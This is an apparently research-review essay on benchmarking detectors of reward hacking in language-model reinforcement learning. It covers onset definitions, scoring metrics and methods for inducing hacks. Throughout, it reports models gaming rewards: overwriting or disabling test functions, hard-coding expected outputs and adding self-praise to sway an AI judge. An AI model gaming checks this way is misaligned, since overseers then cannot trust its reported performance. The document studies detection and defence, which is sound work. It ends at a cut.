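# Validity of Benchmarks for Reward-Hacking Detectors When Researchers Define the Onset

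## What a reward-hacking detector is scored against

A reward-hacking detector checks whether a language model in training has begun to earn reward without doing what its developers wanted. It may be a second language model that reads transcripts, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations, or a rule that searches submitted code for suspicious edits. Researchers usually publish a detector with a score, which they compute by comparing the detector's output with a correct answer. For reward hacking, they have to produce that answer themselves by deciding what counts as hacking, finding or making training runs that contain it and, if they want to know when it started, choosing a training step as the onset.

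### Rewards, proxies and hacks

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic version, in which a separate reward model trained on people's preferences gives the score. It also describes a newer version for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. A rollout is one attempt, including its reasoning, actions and output. The model produces a batch of rollouts at each training step, and a run is one complete course of steps. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs on programming exercises, with more than 75,000 steps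 and 19.3 million rollouts, or roughly 250 rollouts a step.

The proxy reward is the score used in training. It stands in for performance on the intended task, which developers can rarely measure directly, and every kind of proxy loses some information. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a reward model reduces varied human judgements to one number, an AI judge introduces its own errors, and a program that checks final answers does not check how the model reached them. A gold reward measures the intended task better, and researchers withhold it from training to use as a reference. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests and used the complete set as the gold reward. In their main experiment, the pass rate on the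 proxy tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the gold tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Such a gap is the observable sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding example in which a model has to solve Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and can edit both its solution file and the test file. The model replaces the function that verifies the answer with one that always reports a pass. The model gets a perfect reward without solving the puzzle, and anyone who reads the edit can see what happened.

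The onset of hacking is less clear when a model is rewarded for text that another model judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer health questions, with another language model grading the answers against a rubric, and added a bonus for answers that contained self-praise. The model began ending its answers by saying how well they served the user. Its final score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the model before any of this training. But a single sentence calling an answer complete is hardly fraudulent, so it is hard to identify the first answer that counts as a hack.

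### Three tasks under one name

"Detecting reward hacking" covers at least three different jobs, and each needs a different kind of correct answer.

One task is to classify a single rollout. The detector gets a transcript and returns a verdict or a suspicion score, so the benchmark needs a label for every rollout. Beigi and colleagues label a solution a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the gold tests. They label it "narrow-honest" if it passes the proxy tests but scores between 0.1 and 0.8 on the gold tests, so raising the 0.1 threshold would reclassify some honest solutions as hacks. Gold tests can also produce false positives. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that held-out tests flagged legitimate programs that were correct but slow, or that missed an edge case.

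Even with a clear rule, researchers can disagree about what a rollout must contain to count as a hack. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's activations. They used 553 responses, which they labelled by applying fixed rules only to the final answer. The monitor flagged every response labelled as a hack, and 14 others. Those 14 count as false alarms under the rules, but a language-model judge had marked hacking-related passages in ten of them. In one, the model commits to an exploit in its reasoning but stops before writing any code that could be checked against the rules. Whether the monitor was wrong there depends on whether a hack begins with the plan or with the submission, which can't be determined from the detector's score.

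Another task is to locate the onset in a finished run, where the detector has the whole log and must name the training step at which hacking began. Rollout labels alone don't determine that step, because a model may hack once in a thousand attempts from the first day, so researchers have to define how much hacking counts as an onset. Deng and colleagues require hacking in half of all rollouts, whereas Beigi and colleagues require it in a quarter at two consecutive evaluations. The benchmark therefore needs a reference onset, which is a step or interval of steps treated as correct under a stated definition. In CHERRL, the test environment that Wang and colleagues built, the reference for one self-praise run is step 478, with an interval from 478 to 492, and the answer from one version of their detection agent was 482. The agent compared early outputs with late ones and narrowed down the range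 between them, which it could do only because the run was over. This task also has far fewer test items than rollout classification, because a run yields thousands of rollouts but only one onset. Wang and colleagues compare detectors on six runs.

The third job is to raise an alarm during the run. At step 200, the detector and whoever sets its threshold may use only what happened up to that step. Scoring this job again requires a reference onset, along with clean runs, in which no hacking ever occurs. Without clean runs, we can't tell whether an alarm forty steps early responded to a real warning sign or the detector always goes off around then. Beigi and colleagues make a claim of this kind. They report that a score based on direct questions to the model passes 0.35 near step 124, and that sustained hacking follows near step 164. But they call the 0.35 descriptive, and a live alarm would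 need a threshold fixed beforehand.

SimHack addresses a related but different task. Deng and colleagues predict the onset before training starts, from runs that are shorter or use less compute, and the correct answer is the spread of onset steps across repeated runs of the same training recipe.

The material used to score a detector usually comes from one of three sources. Researchers may plant an exploit, such as a test file the model can overwrite or a judge with a known weakness, and train until the model uses it. They may train against a learned reward model past the point where a gold reward stops improving, which is called overoptimization. Or they may collect real or synthetic transcripts and have people or rules label them.

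### Reading the scores

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 rollouts, of which 100 are hacks. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest rollouts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 hacks and 45 of 900 honest rollouts. Its recall, the share of hacks it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest rollouts it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80 of 125, or 64%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that never flagged anything would get 90%.

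Precision depends on how common hacking is. Earlier in training, when only 10 rollouts in 1,000 are hacks, the same detector still catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the rest. Only 8 of its roughly 58 flags are then correct, so precision drops to 14%. The share of hacks rises as a run slides into hacking, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision around the onset. With 250 honest rollouts per step, a 5% false-positive rate also produces about a dozen false flags at every step, starting with the first. Even a good rollout classifier therefore needs a rule for how many flags should trigger an alarm.

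All these figures assume a threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hack. If three hacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest rollouts score 0.6 and 0.2, the hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

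AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks transcripts, so it can be high even when the threshold is badly placed. In RH-Detect, GPT-5 Nano reached an AUROC of 0.817 as a detector, far above chance, but its suspicion scores were generally high, and it flagged 35% of the clean transcripts at the common cut-off of 0.5. A single threshold can also work for some hacks and miss others. An untrained detector tested in *hacktrace* (2026) scored 0.995 on answers hard-coded to fit read-only tests and 0.672 on tampering with editable tests. With a single threshold for all shortcuts, it caught 68% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

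The names of metrics also need checking. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports that its best model detects 63% of the hacks in TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts. But the paper defines this "detection rate" as a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the hacked and benign classes. The 63% is therefore not recall and can't be compared directly with the 68% from *hacktrace*.

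### An early version: spotting aberrant policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, posed a detection problem of this sort for agents in simulated environments such as traffic control and pandemic response. They found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones, and that the change could come abruptly once capability passed some threshold. Abrupt changes are hard to predict by extrapolating from weaker agents, so the researchers proposed anomaly detection. The detector receives a trusted policy (an agent's learned way of choosing actions) and an unknown policy, and has to decide whether the unknown one is aberrant.

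One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the benchmark left out the ambiguous ones. The baseline detectors measured the distance between the unknown policy's action distribution and the trusted policy's, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and then took the mean or range of those distances over a rollout. Each detector scored an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one subtask.

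Leaving out the ambiguous policies was reasonable for judging whether a finished policy is bad. Onset detection cannot exclude ambiguous behavior, because a run may spend a long time between acceptable and problematic, and the reference onset has to fall somewhere in that period.

Deshpande and colleagues later applied the anomaly framing to language models. When they showed the detector several transcripts together, some hacked and some benign, instead of one at a time, the best model's score rose from 45% to the 63% reported above. The hacks were the same in both conditions, so a benchmark score depends partly on how the benchmark's designers present the material.

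### What validity means here

A benchmark for reward-hacking detectors is valid to the extent that a higher score shows a better ability to notice hacking in runs nobody staged. Correct scoring doesn't guarantee this. In TRACE, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts from a list of 54 kinds of exploit, and three software engineers reviewed them for realism, accepting about 81%. A high score on TRACE shows that a detector recognises hacks as Claude writes them on request. That ability may well carry over to hacks a model finds during training, but the engineers' approval is only evidence that the transcripts look plausible.

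RH-Detect gives the best available hint of whether a detector's performance carries over from one dataset to another, because it runs the same detectors on several. Its best detector has a pooled AUROC of 0.962. Quan and colleagues warn that pooling can inflate a detector's score, because the detector gets credit for ranking the easy hacks in one dataset above the easy honest transcripts in another. On TRACE and MALT, the two datasets with long tool-using transcripts, the four strongest detectors tested on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the other sources, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector overall, was more accurate on these two datasets, so the ranking of detectors also depends partly on the dataset. Quan and colleagues don't attribute these differences to tool use itself, because the tasks, transcript length, method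 of eliciting hacks and labelling method also differ.

A more direct test would rank detectors on arranged hacks and again on natural ones, then check whether the ranking stays the same. RH-Detect makes this partly possible by recording whether the hack in each transcript arose without an explicit instruction or was deliberately elicited. The split is rough because a model that wasn't told to hack may still have been working in an environment where someone left the loophole on purpose.

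## Choosing what counts as the onset

Reward hacking usually takes place over many steps, so the same alarm can count as a late detection or an early warning, depending on which step researchers choose as the onset.

An invented run makes the difference easy to calculate. Let the hack rate, the share of rollouts at step t that are hacks, be

h(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 200)/25)).

The hack rate follows a logistic curve that starts at about 3 hacks in 10,000 rollouts, climbs fastest at step 200 and then levels off towards 100%. It first reaches 1% at step 86, 5% at step 127, 25% at step 173 and 50% at step 200. If a detector raises an alarm at step 150, the choice of onset determines whether that alarm is late or early. It is 64 steps late if the onset is the 1% crossing, 23 steps late for 5%, 23 steps early for 25% and 50 steps early for 50%.

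### Five definitions

Researchers use at least five definitions of onset. In the table, k(t) is the number of hacks among the rollouts at step t, P(t) and G(t) are the average proxy and gold rewards, and m(t) is the share of high-scoring outputs that use a known shortcut. The last column gives steps for the invented run, based on some extra assumptions about rewards explained below.

| Definition | Formula | Event | Step |
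|---|---|---|---|
| First observed hack | min{t : k(t) ≥ 1} | Discovery | About 7 or 45 |
| Hack rate reaches 5% | min{t : h(t) ≥ 0.05} | Spread | 127 |
| Hack rate reaches 50% | min{t : h(t) ≥ 0.5} | Dominance | 200 |
| Proxy and gold differ by 0.1 | min{t : P(t) − G(t) ≥ 0.1} | Divergence | 146 or 166 |
| Gold reward peaks | the t that maximises G(t) | Harm | About 126 to 173 |
| Gap and shortcut together | min{t : P(t) − G(t) ≥ 0.1 and m(t) ≥ 0.25} | Spread of a known exploit that pays | 173 |

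Defining the onset as the first observed hack requires no threshold. That hack is also the earliest evidence that a loophole exists, which is useful to anyone trying to close it. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) applies a similar definition to 57 sessions in which AI agents hacked research tasks without being told to. It defines the onset as the first recorded step showing a tendency to exploit the evaluation, and the researchers could identify such a step in 51 of the sessions. But those steps are actions within a single session, whereas in a training run the first observed hack depends on how many rollouts are available to inspect.

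The chance of seeing no hack up to step T is the product of (1 − h(t))ⁿ over those steps, where h(t) is the hack rate at step t and n is the number of rollouts per step. The median step of the first observed hack is where this chance falls below one half. For the same hack rates, that is about step 7 with 256 rollouts per step and about step 45 with 16. The first observed hack is also very sensitive to labelling errors. If a labeller wrongly marks one honest rollout in a thousand as a hack, 256 rollouts per step will yield a false hack about every four steps, and the first "hack" in this run will probably be false.

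A threshold on the hack rate depends less on sample size and is easy to state and to compute once the rollouts have labels. In the invented run, the rate reaches the 25% threshold of Beigi and colleagues 27 steps before the 50% threshold of Deng and colleagues. The rate reaches a threshold τ at step 200 + 25 ln(τ/(1 − τ)), rounded up, so the number of steps between two thresholds is proportional to the coefficient 25, which sets how slowly hacking spreads. If the coefficient were 5, the rate would go from 1% to 50% in about 23 steps rather than 115, and the choice of threshold would matter much less.

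Thresholds don't remove the sampling problem completely, because researchers see only an estimate of h(t). With 16 rollouts per step, four hacks produce an observed rate of 25%, which can happen by chance. In the invented run, the true rate reaches 25% at step 173, but the median step at which the observed rate first reaches 25% is around 146 with 16 rollouts and around 170 with 256. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can also make hacking itself take over earlier, and they suggest that the model is then more likely to discover a rare hack that training can reinforce. Comparing runs with different numbers of rollouts therefore mixes differences in the model's behavior with differences in how accurately researchers can measure it.

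Measuring the gap between proxy and gold reward doesn't require labeling any rollouts, so it can reveal an exploit that nobody thought to look for. But the gap depends on how much each hack gains as well as how often hacks occur. Suppose that a hack scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the gold reward, and that honest rollouts score the same on both. The average gap then equals the hack rate and reaches 0.1 at step 146. If a hack gains only half a point over its gold score, the same gap requires hacking in 20% of rollouts, which happens at step 166. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the gap also changes with the proxy's units or offset, so comparing it across unrelated benchmarks requires calibration. The paper suggests also reporting how much the gap has changed from its value before training, to distinguish a proxy that always scored too high from one that the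 model is learning to exploit.

The gold reward's peak is closest to what a developer cares about, because training past it makes the model worse at the intended task. But when the peak comes depends on both how quickly the model is learning and how much it hacks. Suppose hacks earn no gold reward and honest rollouts succeed at a rate a(t), so that G(t) = (1 − h(t))a(t). Setting the derivative to zero shows that G peaks when the proportional growth of a(t) per step equals h(t)/25. If a(t) grows by 0.2% per step, G peaks at a hack rate of 5%, near step 126. If it grows by 1% per step, G peaks at a hack rate of 25%, near step 173. Faster progress on the task can therefore hide the damage from hacking for almost fifty more steps.

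In the main experiment of Beigi and colleagues, the gold pass rate peaked about 64 steps before the hack rate reached its threshold. During the transition, more solutions passed the proxy tests but only some of the gold tests, so performance on the real task was already declining while few solutions met the definition of a hack. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an exploit can also raise the proxy score and leave task quality unchanged. A run with such an exploit may contain plenty of hacking but no peak in task quality to mark it.

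The joint condition, which Wang and colleagues use, requires both a reward gap and frequent use of a particular shortcut. Either signal alone is ambiguous. A gap can open because the proxy tests are easier than the gold tests, and a habit such as closing with a kind phrase can become common without earning any reward. Requiring both ties the extra reward to a cause, but researchers can apply the condition only if they know the shortcut in advance. If both signals only rise, the joint onset is the step at which the later one crosses its threshold. In the invented run, that is step 173, assuming the shortcut's share follows h(t).

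Wang and colleagues' onset condition doesn't require harm, since it doesn't check whether the true reward has stopped rising. This is a little odd, because in their definition of reward hacking, the judge's bias contributes more and more to the reward while the true reward stays flat or falls.

### What else the definition has to settle

Two groups that agree on "25% of rollouts" may still be measuring different things, because one may count failed attempts and the other may not. In one environment built by Deng and colleagues, the prompt mentions a test function, run_tests(), without showing it, so the model can write its own. They count a rollout as a hack if the model's tests pass and its code is wrong. They also count rollouts in which the model wrote harmful tests but still failed, or wrote them alongside correct code. Tests are harmful if they accept a trivial placeholder, reject the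 reference solution or are strictly weaker than the real tests. Counting all of these rollouts makes sense for studying a model's willingness to cheat, but those with correct code aren't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the model has done the task.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) counts only successful hacks, which are programs that pass the visible tests but fail a separate check of correctness. Counting successes instead of attempts can delay the onset considerably. If h(t) in the invented run counts attempts and only half of them succeed, attempts reach 25% at step 173, but successes don't reach 25% until step 200 and never reach 50%.

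Partly correct solutions are harder to classify. A program that passes the visible tests and fails some hidden ones may have the visible answers written into it, or it may be an honest attempt that missed an edge case. Lu and colleagues treat correctness as all or nothing, so they count both as hacks. Beigi and colleagues put most of these solutions in a "narrow-honest" class. Deng and colleagues are stricter still in their second environment, where a hack has to pass every example in the prompt and none of the other tests, and anything in between goes into a category called "other". They had a practical reason to care about the distinction, because a looser label would have mixed hard-coding with more ordinary mistakes. Among solutions that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated training.

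Researchers also have to decide whether the hack rate must stay above the threshold after crossing it. If it doesn't have to, one unlucky batch can set the onset. Beigi and colleagues guard against this by requiring two consecutive evaluations above the threshold, but they describe the onset as the first checkpoint at which this rule holds. That could mean the first or the second of the pair, and if evaluations were twenty steps apart, the two readings would differ by twenty steps.

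Lu and colleagues define the onset more explicitly, as the earliest step at which the average hack rate over the last ten steps is at least 20%, provided that it stays at or above 10% for the next twenty. This gives step 72 in their run with no countermeasures. Nobody can confirm the onset until twenty steps after it occurs. That delay is fine for a reference answer, which researchers compute after the run, but it makes the definition unsuitable for a live alarm.

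Their ten-step trailing average also delays the measured onset. While the hack rate is rising, the average lags by about four and a half steps because it describes the middle of its window better than the end. In the invented run, the hack rate reaches 20% at step 166 and the trailing average does so at step 170. An average centred on the current step, like the one Wang and colleagues use, avoids most of this lag but needs data from later steps. A four-step delay matters little when a detector's lead time is fifty steps, but it matters more when comparing two detectors whose lead times differ by five.

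Some runs never cross the threshold. Lu and colleagues list the onset of these runs as "never". Deng and colleagues set it to the last training step, which lets them include these runs in their averages but can make a prediction look better than it is. They tested their simulator on eight training recipes and reported an average relative error of 11.3% in the median onset. For the one recipe with a lower learning rate, the error is exactly zero, both for the simulator and for a baseline that uses other real runs. The most likely explanation is that most of these runs, real and simulated, never reached 50%, so the median onset was the last step in each case. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

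### Evidence from sepsis prediction

Hospital researchers have measured how much the definition of onset can change a sepsis detector's score. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment matters, so researchers have built many models to predict it, but hospital records have no entry for when it begins. Researchers have to reconstruct the onset from other recorded events, much as those who build reward-hacking benchmarks do from rollouts.

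Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three readings of one standard definition, which requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. The onset could be the time of the organ dysfunction, the time when doctors first suspected infection (judged from blood cultures and antibiotics) or whichever came first. The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The researchers trained three kinds of model against each definition, making nine in all, to give an hourly risk of sepsis with a six-hour horizon. These are the AUROCs on the test patients:

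| Model | Organ dysfunction | Suspected infection | Earlier of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Cox survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The trees score highest in every column and the Cox model scores lowest. But the Cox model under the easiest definition (0.844) beats the trees under the hardest (0.829), so a reader comparing two papers that each reported one of those numbers would have picked the worse model. Scores differed by up to about 6 points between definitions for the same model, and by up to about 5 points between models under the same definition.

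Much of the difference in scores between onset definitions came from which patients remained in the study. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and an earlier onset definition puts more people in that group. When they applied the strictest version of the exclusion to all three definitions, the spread across definitions shrank from 6.3 points to 1.2 for the neural network and from 4.0 to 2.2 for the trees. A reward-hacking benchmark could have the same problem if it drops runs with too few clean steps before the onset, because moving the onset changes which runs it keeps. However, changing the time window in which Cohen and colleagues looked for organ dysfunction had little effect on the scores, even though it changed the number of patients considerably.

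Cohen and colleagues retrained the models for each definition, so their results combine the effects of training on a different target and being scored against it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, kept the model fixed. They ran a widely used commercial model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters and scored it under three established definitions: one for surveillance (ASE), one for clinical research (Sepsis-3) and one for hospital quality reporting (SEP-1). The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 respectively, and the median lead time was 1.4, 3.4 and 4.5 hours.

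As with the alarm at step 150, the model appeared to give more warning when the definition placed the onset later. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours under ASE, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 under SEP-1. The definitions also select different patients, from 2,366 cases under SEP-1 to 5,832 under Sepsis-3, so timing can't fully explain the difference in lead times. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (2021), a systematic review, makes the same point about the field in general, that a definition changes both how common sepsis is and how hard it is to predict, and that the two effects are difficult to separate.

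Sepsis is only an analogy, and the effects may differ in size for reward hacking. The same mechanism should still apply, since it requires only a gradual process and several defensible places to mark its start.

### One threshold or several

Cohen and colleagues conclude that their field needs a single gold-standard definition, and the same argument applies to reward hacking. With a common threshold, readers could compare detectors from different papers, and a researcher whose alarm came at step 150 couldn't choose the 50% crossing after the fact and claim a fifty-step lead. Fixing the rule before the runs, as Lu and colleagues did, also prevents this, but it doesn't help readers compare papers that use different rules.

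People want detectors for different purposes, which is a reason to test them against several thresholds. Someone repairing a training environment wants to know about the first successful exploit, while someone deciding when to stop a run cares more about when the gold reward peaks. Deng and colleagues want to choose among training recipes, so they have reason to ask when hacking takes over. Dutta and colleagues defend testing against several sepsis definitions on similar grounds. A single threshold can also favor a detector that happens to suit it. For example, a detector that responds only once a third of rollouts are hacks would appear to give early warning if onset were set at 50%, but it would be useless for catching the first exploits.

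Reporting several thresholds is the better choice, but only if a benchmark's designers fix the list in advance and report every entry.

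## Producing runs with planted exploits

A benchmark needs runs in which hacking begins, however it defines onset, and ordinary training produces few usable ones. Before training on a set of LeetCode programming exercises, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, hacks or tries to hack in only about 0.09% of its attempts. At that rate, researchers would need about 1.1 million attempts to collect 1,000 examples, and they would still have to identify those examples among the rest.

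Natural hacks are also hard to confirm. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that in the large environments where frontier models train, the true reward takes a lot of computation, depends on judgement and is accessible only through private infrastructure. Outside researchers can rarely check whether a suspicious solution did the task, let alone identify the step at which such solutions began.

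Researchers therefore induce hacks by leaving a loophole in the environment, writing a prompt that permits or hints at cheating, or fine-tuning the model on examples of hacks. They often combine these methods. Each method leaves its own marks on the hacked rollouts, and a detector can score well by learning to recognise those marks rather than the hacking itself.

### Leaving a loophole open

The method closest to natural hacking is to leave a flaw in the environment without telling the model about it. In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-4B medium and hard LeetCode problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. They didn't tell it that any function with that name in its own code would replace the real one. They trained the model for 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step, and in every run it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps.

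By the end, the model hacked on 79% of evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. The researchers had varied the function's name in the evaluation, so the model hadn't just memorised one name.

These runs suit an onset benchmark well because hacking starts close to zero and grows during training, with no instruction to cheat. Training on the same problems with the loophole closed produced almost no hacking, which provides matching clean runs. But the loophole requires every hack to include a new test function. A program that searched for one would catch every hack, and on the final model's evaluation answers it would be right in 79 of 93 cases (85%). A more sophisticated detector could reach a similar score by learning the same cue, and would then miss a model that cheats in another way.

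The wording of the task also matters. In a single run where the prompt explained that run_tests() checks cases and raises an error when one fails, the final hack rate was lower, at about 21%. This is weak evidence, but some of the original hacking may have come from confusion about what the function was for.

Loopholes can also be planted in tasks that don't involve code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduces three environments in which Qwen3-4B hacks. The model can overwrite tests in one, flatter the user in a medical chat and make up facts in a biography task. The biased judge in CHERRL is another planted loophole. A flattering answer has no single line of code that reveals the hack, but a detector can still learn to recognise flattery in general, including flattery that earns no reward.

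Models don't always exploit a planted loophole. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the Countdown puzzle described earlier, and only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though cheating would have earned them reward. Researchers who need a hacking run from a particular model may therefore have to do more than plant a loophole.

### Prompts that permit or suggest cheating

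A prompt can produce hacking much faster. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The system prompt hinted at two exploits: ending the program before any test could run and hard-coding the expected outputs. Each run lasted 24 steps, and in the runs where the model learned to hack, the hack rate reached about 100% by the end.

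Such runs take little compute, but they are awkward for studying onset because if hacking takes over within a 24-step run, there is little room to measure whether an alarm came early. The incorrect tests create another problem, since a correct solution fails them and a model can pass only by cheating or by giving a recognizably wrong answer. A detector could then do very well by checking whether the solution passed, but that check would be useless where honest solutions also pass.

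The prompt can also become a cue. If hacked transcripts contain a hint and clean transcripts come from an environment without one, a detector that reads the whole transcript can tell them apart by the hint alone. Giving both groups the same prompt removes that cue, but it doesn't settle whether taking a shortcut with permission is the same behavior as taking one against instructions. The model may write identical code in both cases, but a detector that reads activations might still distinguish them.

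### Fine-tuning on examples of hacks

Fine-tuning can make a model hack when a loophole alone does not. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their puzzle from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the visible test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed.

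The researchers took the models that had resisted hacking, fine-tuned them on this data, and then trained them by reinforcement learning. Hacking appeared within 100 steps and peaked at 80–90% of rollouts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked. To check that the hacks in the data were responsible, the researchers removed them and repeated the training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its hack rate stayed near zero throughout.

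The number of hacking examples also affects the onset. In another experiment with smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Models given 10% or 20% began hacking earlier than those given 5%. This helps researchers produce runs with different onsets, but it also means that they partly choose the onset when they prepare the data. A detector's average lead time on such runs may depend on that choice.

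Jose and Stastny saw a similar effect without using examples of hacked solutions. They fine-tuned their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. During later reinforcement learning, the model was hacking in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps, sooner than without the documents.

Fine-tuning may also determine how a model cheats. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by disabling the check in the test file, much as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the test file untouched and changed the target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a detector developed on the 7B model could learn to look for edits to the test file and miss every hack by the 3B model.

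Every hack in this environment changes something the model was supposed to leave alone, so comparing the files before and after would catch both kinds. That makes the labels very reliable, but it also gives the benchmark a trivial solution.

### Telling two models apart

Fine-tuning creates a more serious problem when one model supplies the hacks and another supplies the honest answers. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior, for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the "hack" adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game a stated scoring rule, and the "control" adapter on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.

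Their detector reads activations while the model writes. It passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features of which only a few are active at once. A linear classifier then estimates how likely each token is to come from the hack adapter, and the detector averages these estimates over the answer. The training labels record which adapter was running, and nobody checks whether each answer contains a hack.

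The two adapters learned from datasets that differ in much more than honesty. Subject matter, tone, length and formatting could all leave traces in the activations, and any of them would help the classifier. Wilhelm and colleagues gave both adapters the same prompts at test time, which rules out differences between the questions but not differences in how the adapters write.

They also tested the detector on adapters it hadn't seen. These had learned from mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples came from School of Reward Hacks. Wilhelm and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the answers and compared its verdicts with the detector's. These are the F1 scores for answers without written reasoning:

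| Share of School of Reward Hacks | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The detector's average hack probability also rose with the share of School of Reward Hacks in the training data, although it levelled off for Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector generalises to unseen models. However, a classifier that recognises traces of the dataset would produce the same rise, because an adapter trained on more of School of Reward Hacks should resemble the hack adapter more closely in style as well as in honesty.

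The agreement with GPT-4o is better evidence because GPT-4o judged individual answers, but F1 is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were hacks. If 90% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.95. The perfect scores for the control adapters probably reflect agreement that ordinary answers are not hacks.

A stronger test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same adapter. A detector that only recognised the adapter would then have an AUROC of about 0.5, while one that recognised hacking would rank the hacked answers higher. The same confounding can occur when researchers compare early and late checkpoints of a run, because the later model writes differently for many reasons besides hacking.

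### Hacks and honest attempts from one model

*hacktrace* avoids the adapter problem by taking both kinds of transcript from the same model. Its dataset contains 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competitive programming problems. In each attempt, the model has up to three turns to write code, run the visible tests and revise. It can change the test file in one setting but only the solution in the other.

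The prompts are the main cause of the hacks. Both tell the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The version with read-only tests adds that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs counts as success. An earlier version without this explanation produced no cheating in 160 attempts. To address the objection that a model with permission isn't cheating, the paper defines a shortcut by the designer's objective, which is a general solution that passes hidden tests, regardless of what the prompt allows.

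The paper then measured how often the model took shortcuts under a neutral prompt. With read-only tests, it did so in 37 of 4,000 attempts (0.9%), compared with about 22% under the permissive prompt. With editable tests, it took shortcuts in 19.5% of 3,040 attempts when the researchers removed only the "by any means" phrase, compared with 16.3% under the original prompt. The paper concludes that the ability to edit the file mattered and the phrase didn't. The 0.9% figure therefore shows that cheating is rare in one setting, but it can't serve as a general estimate of how often this model cheats unprompted.

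#### Comparing attempts at the same problem

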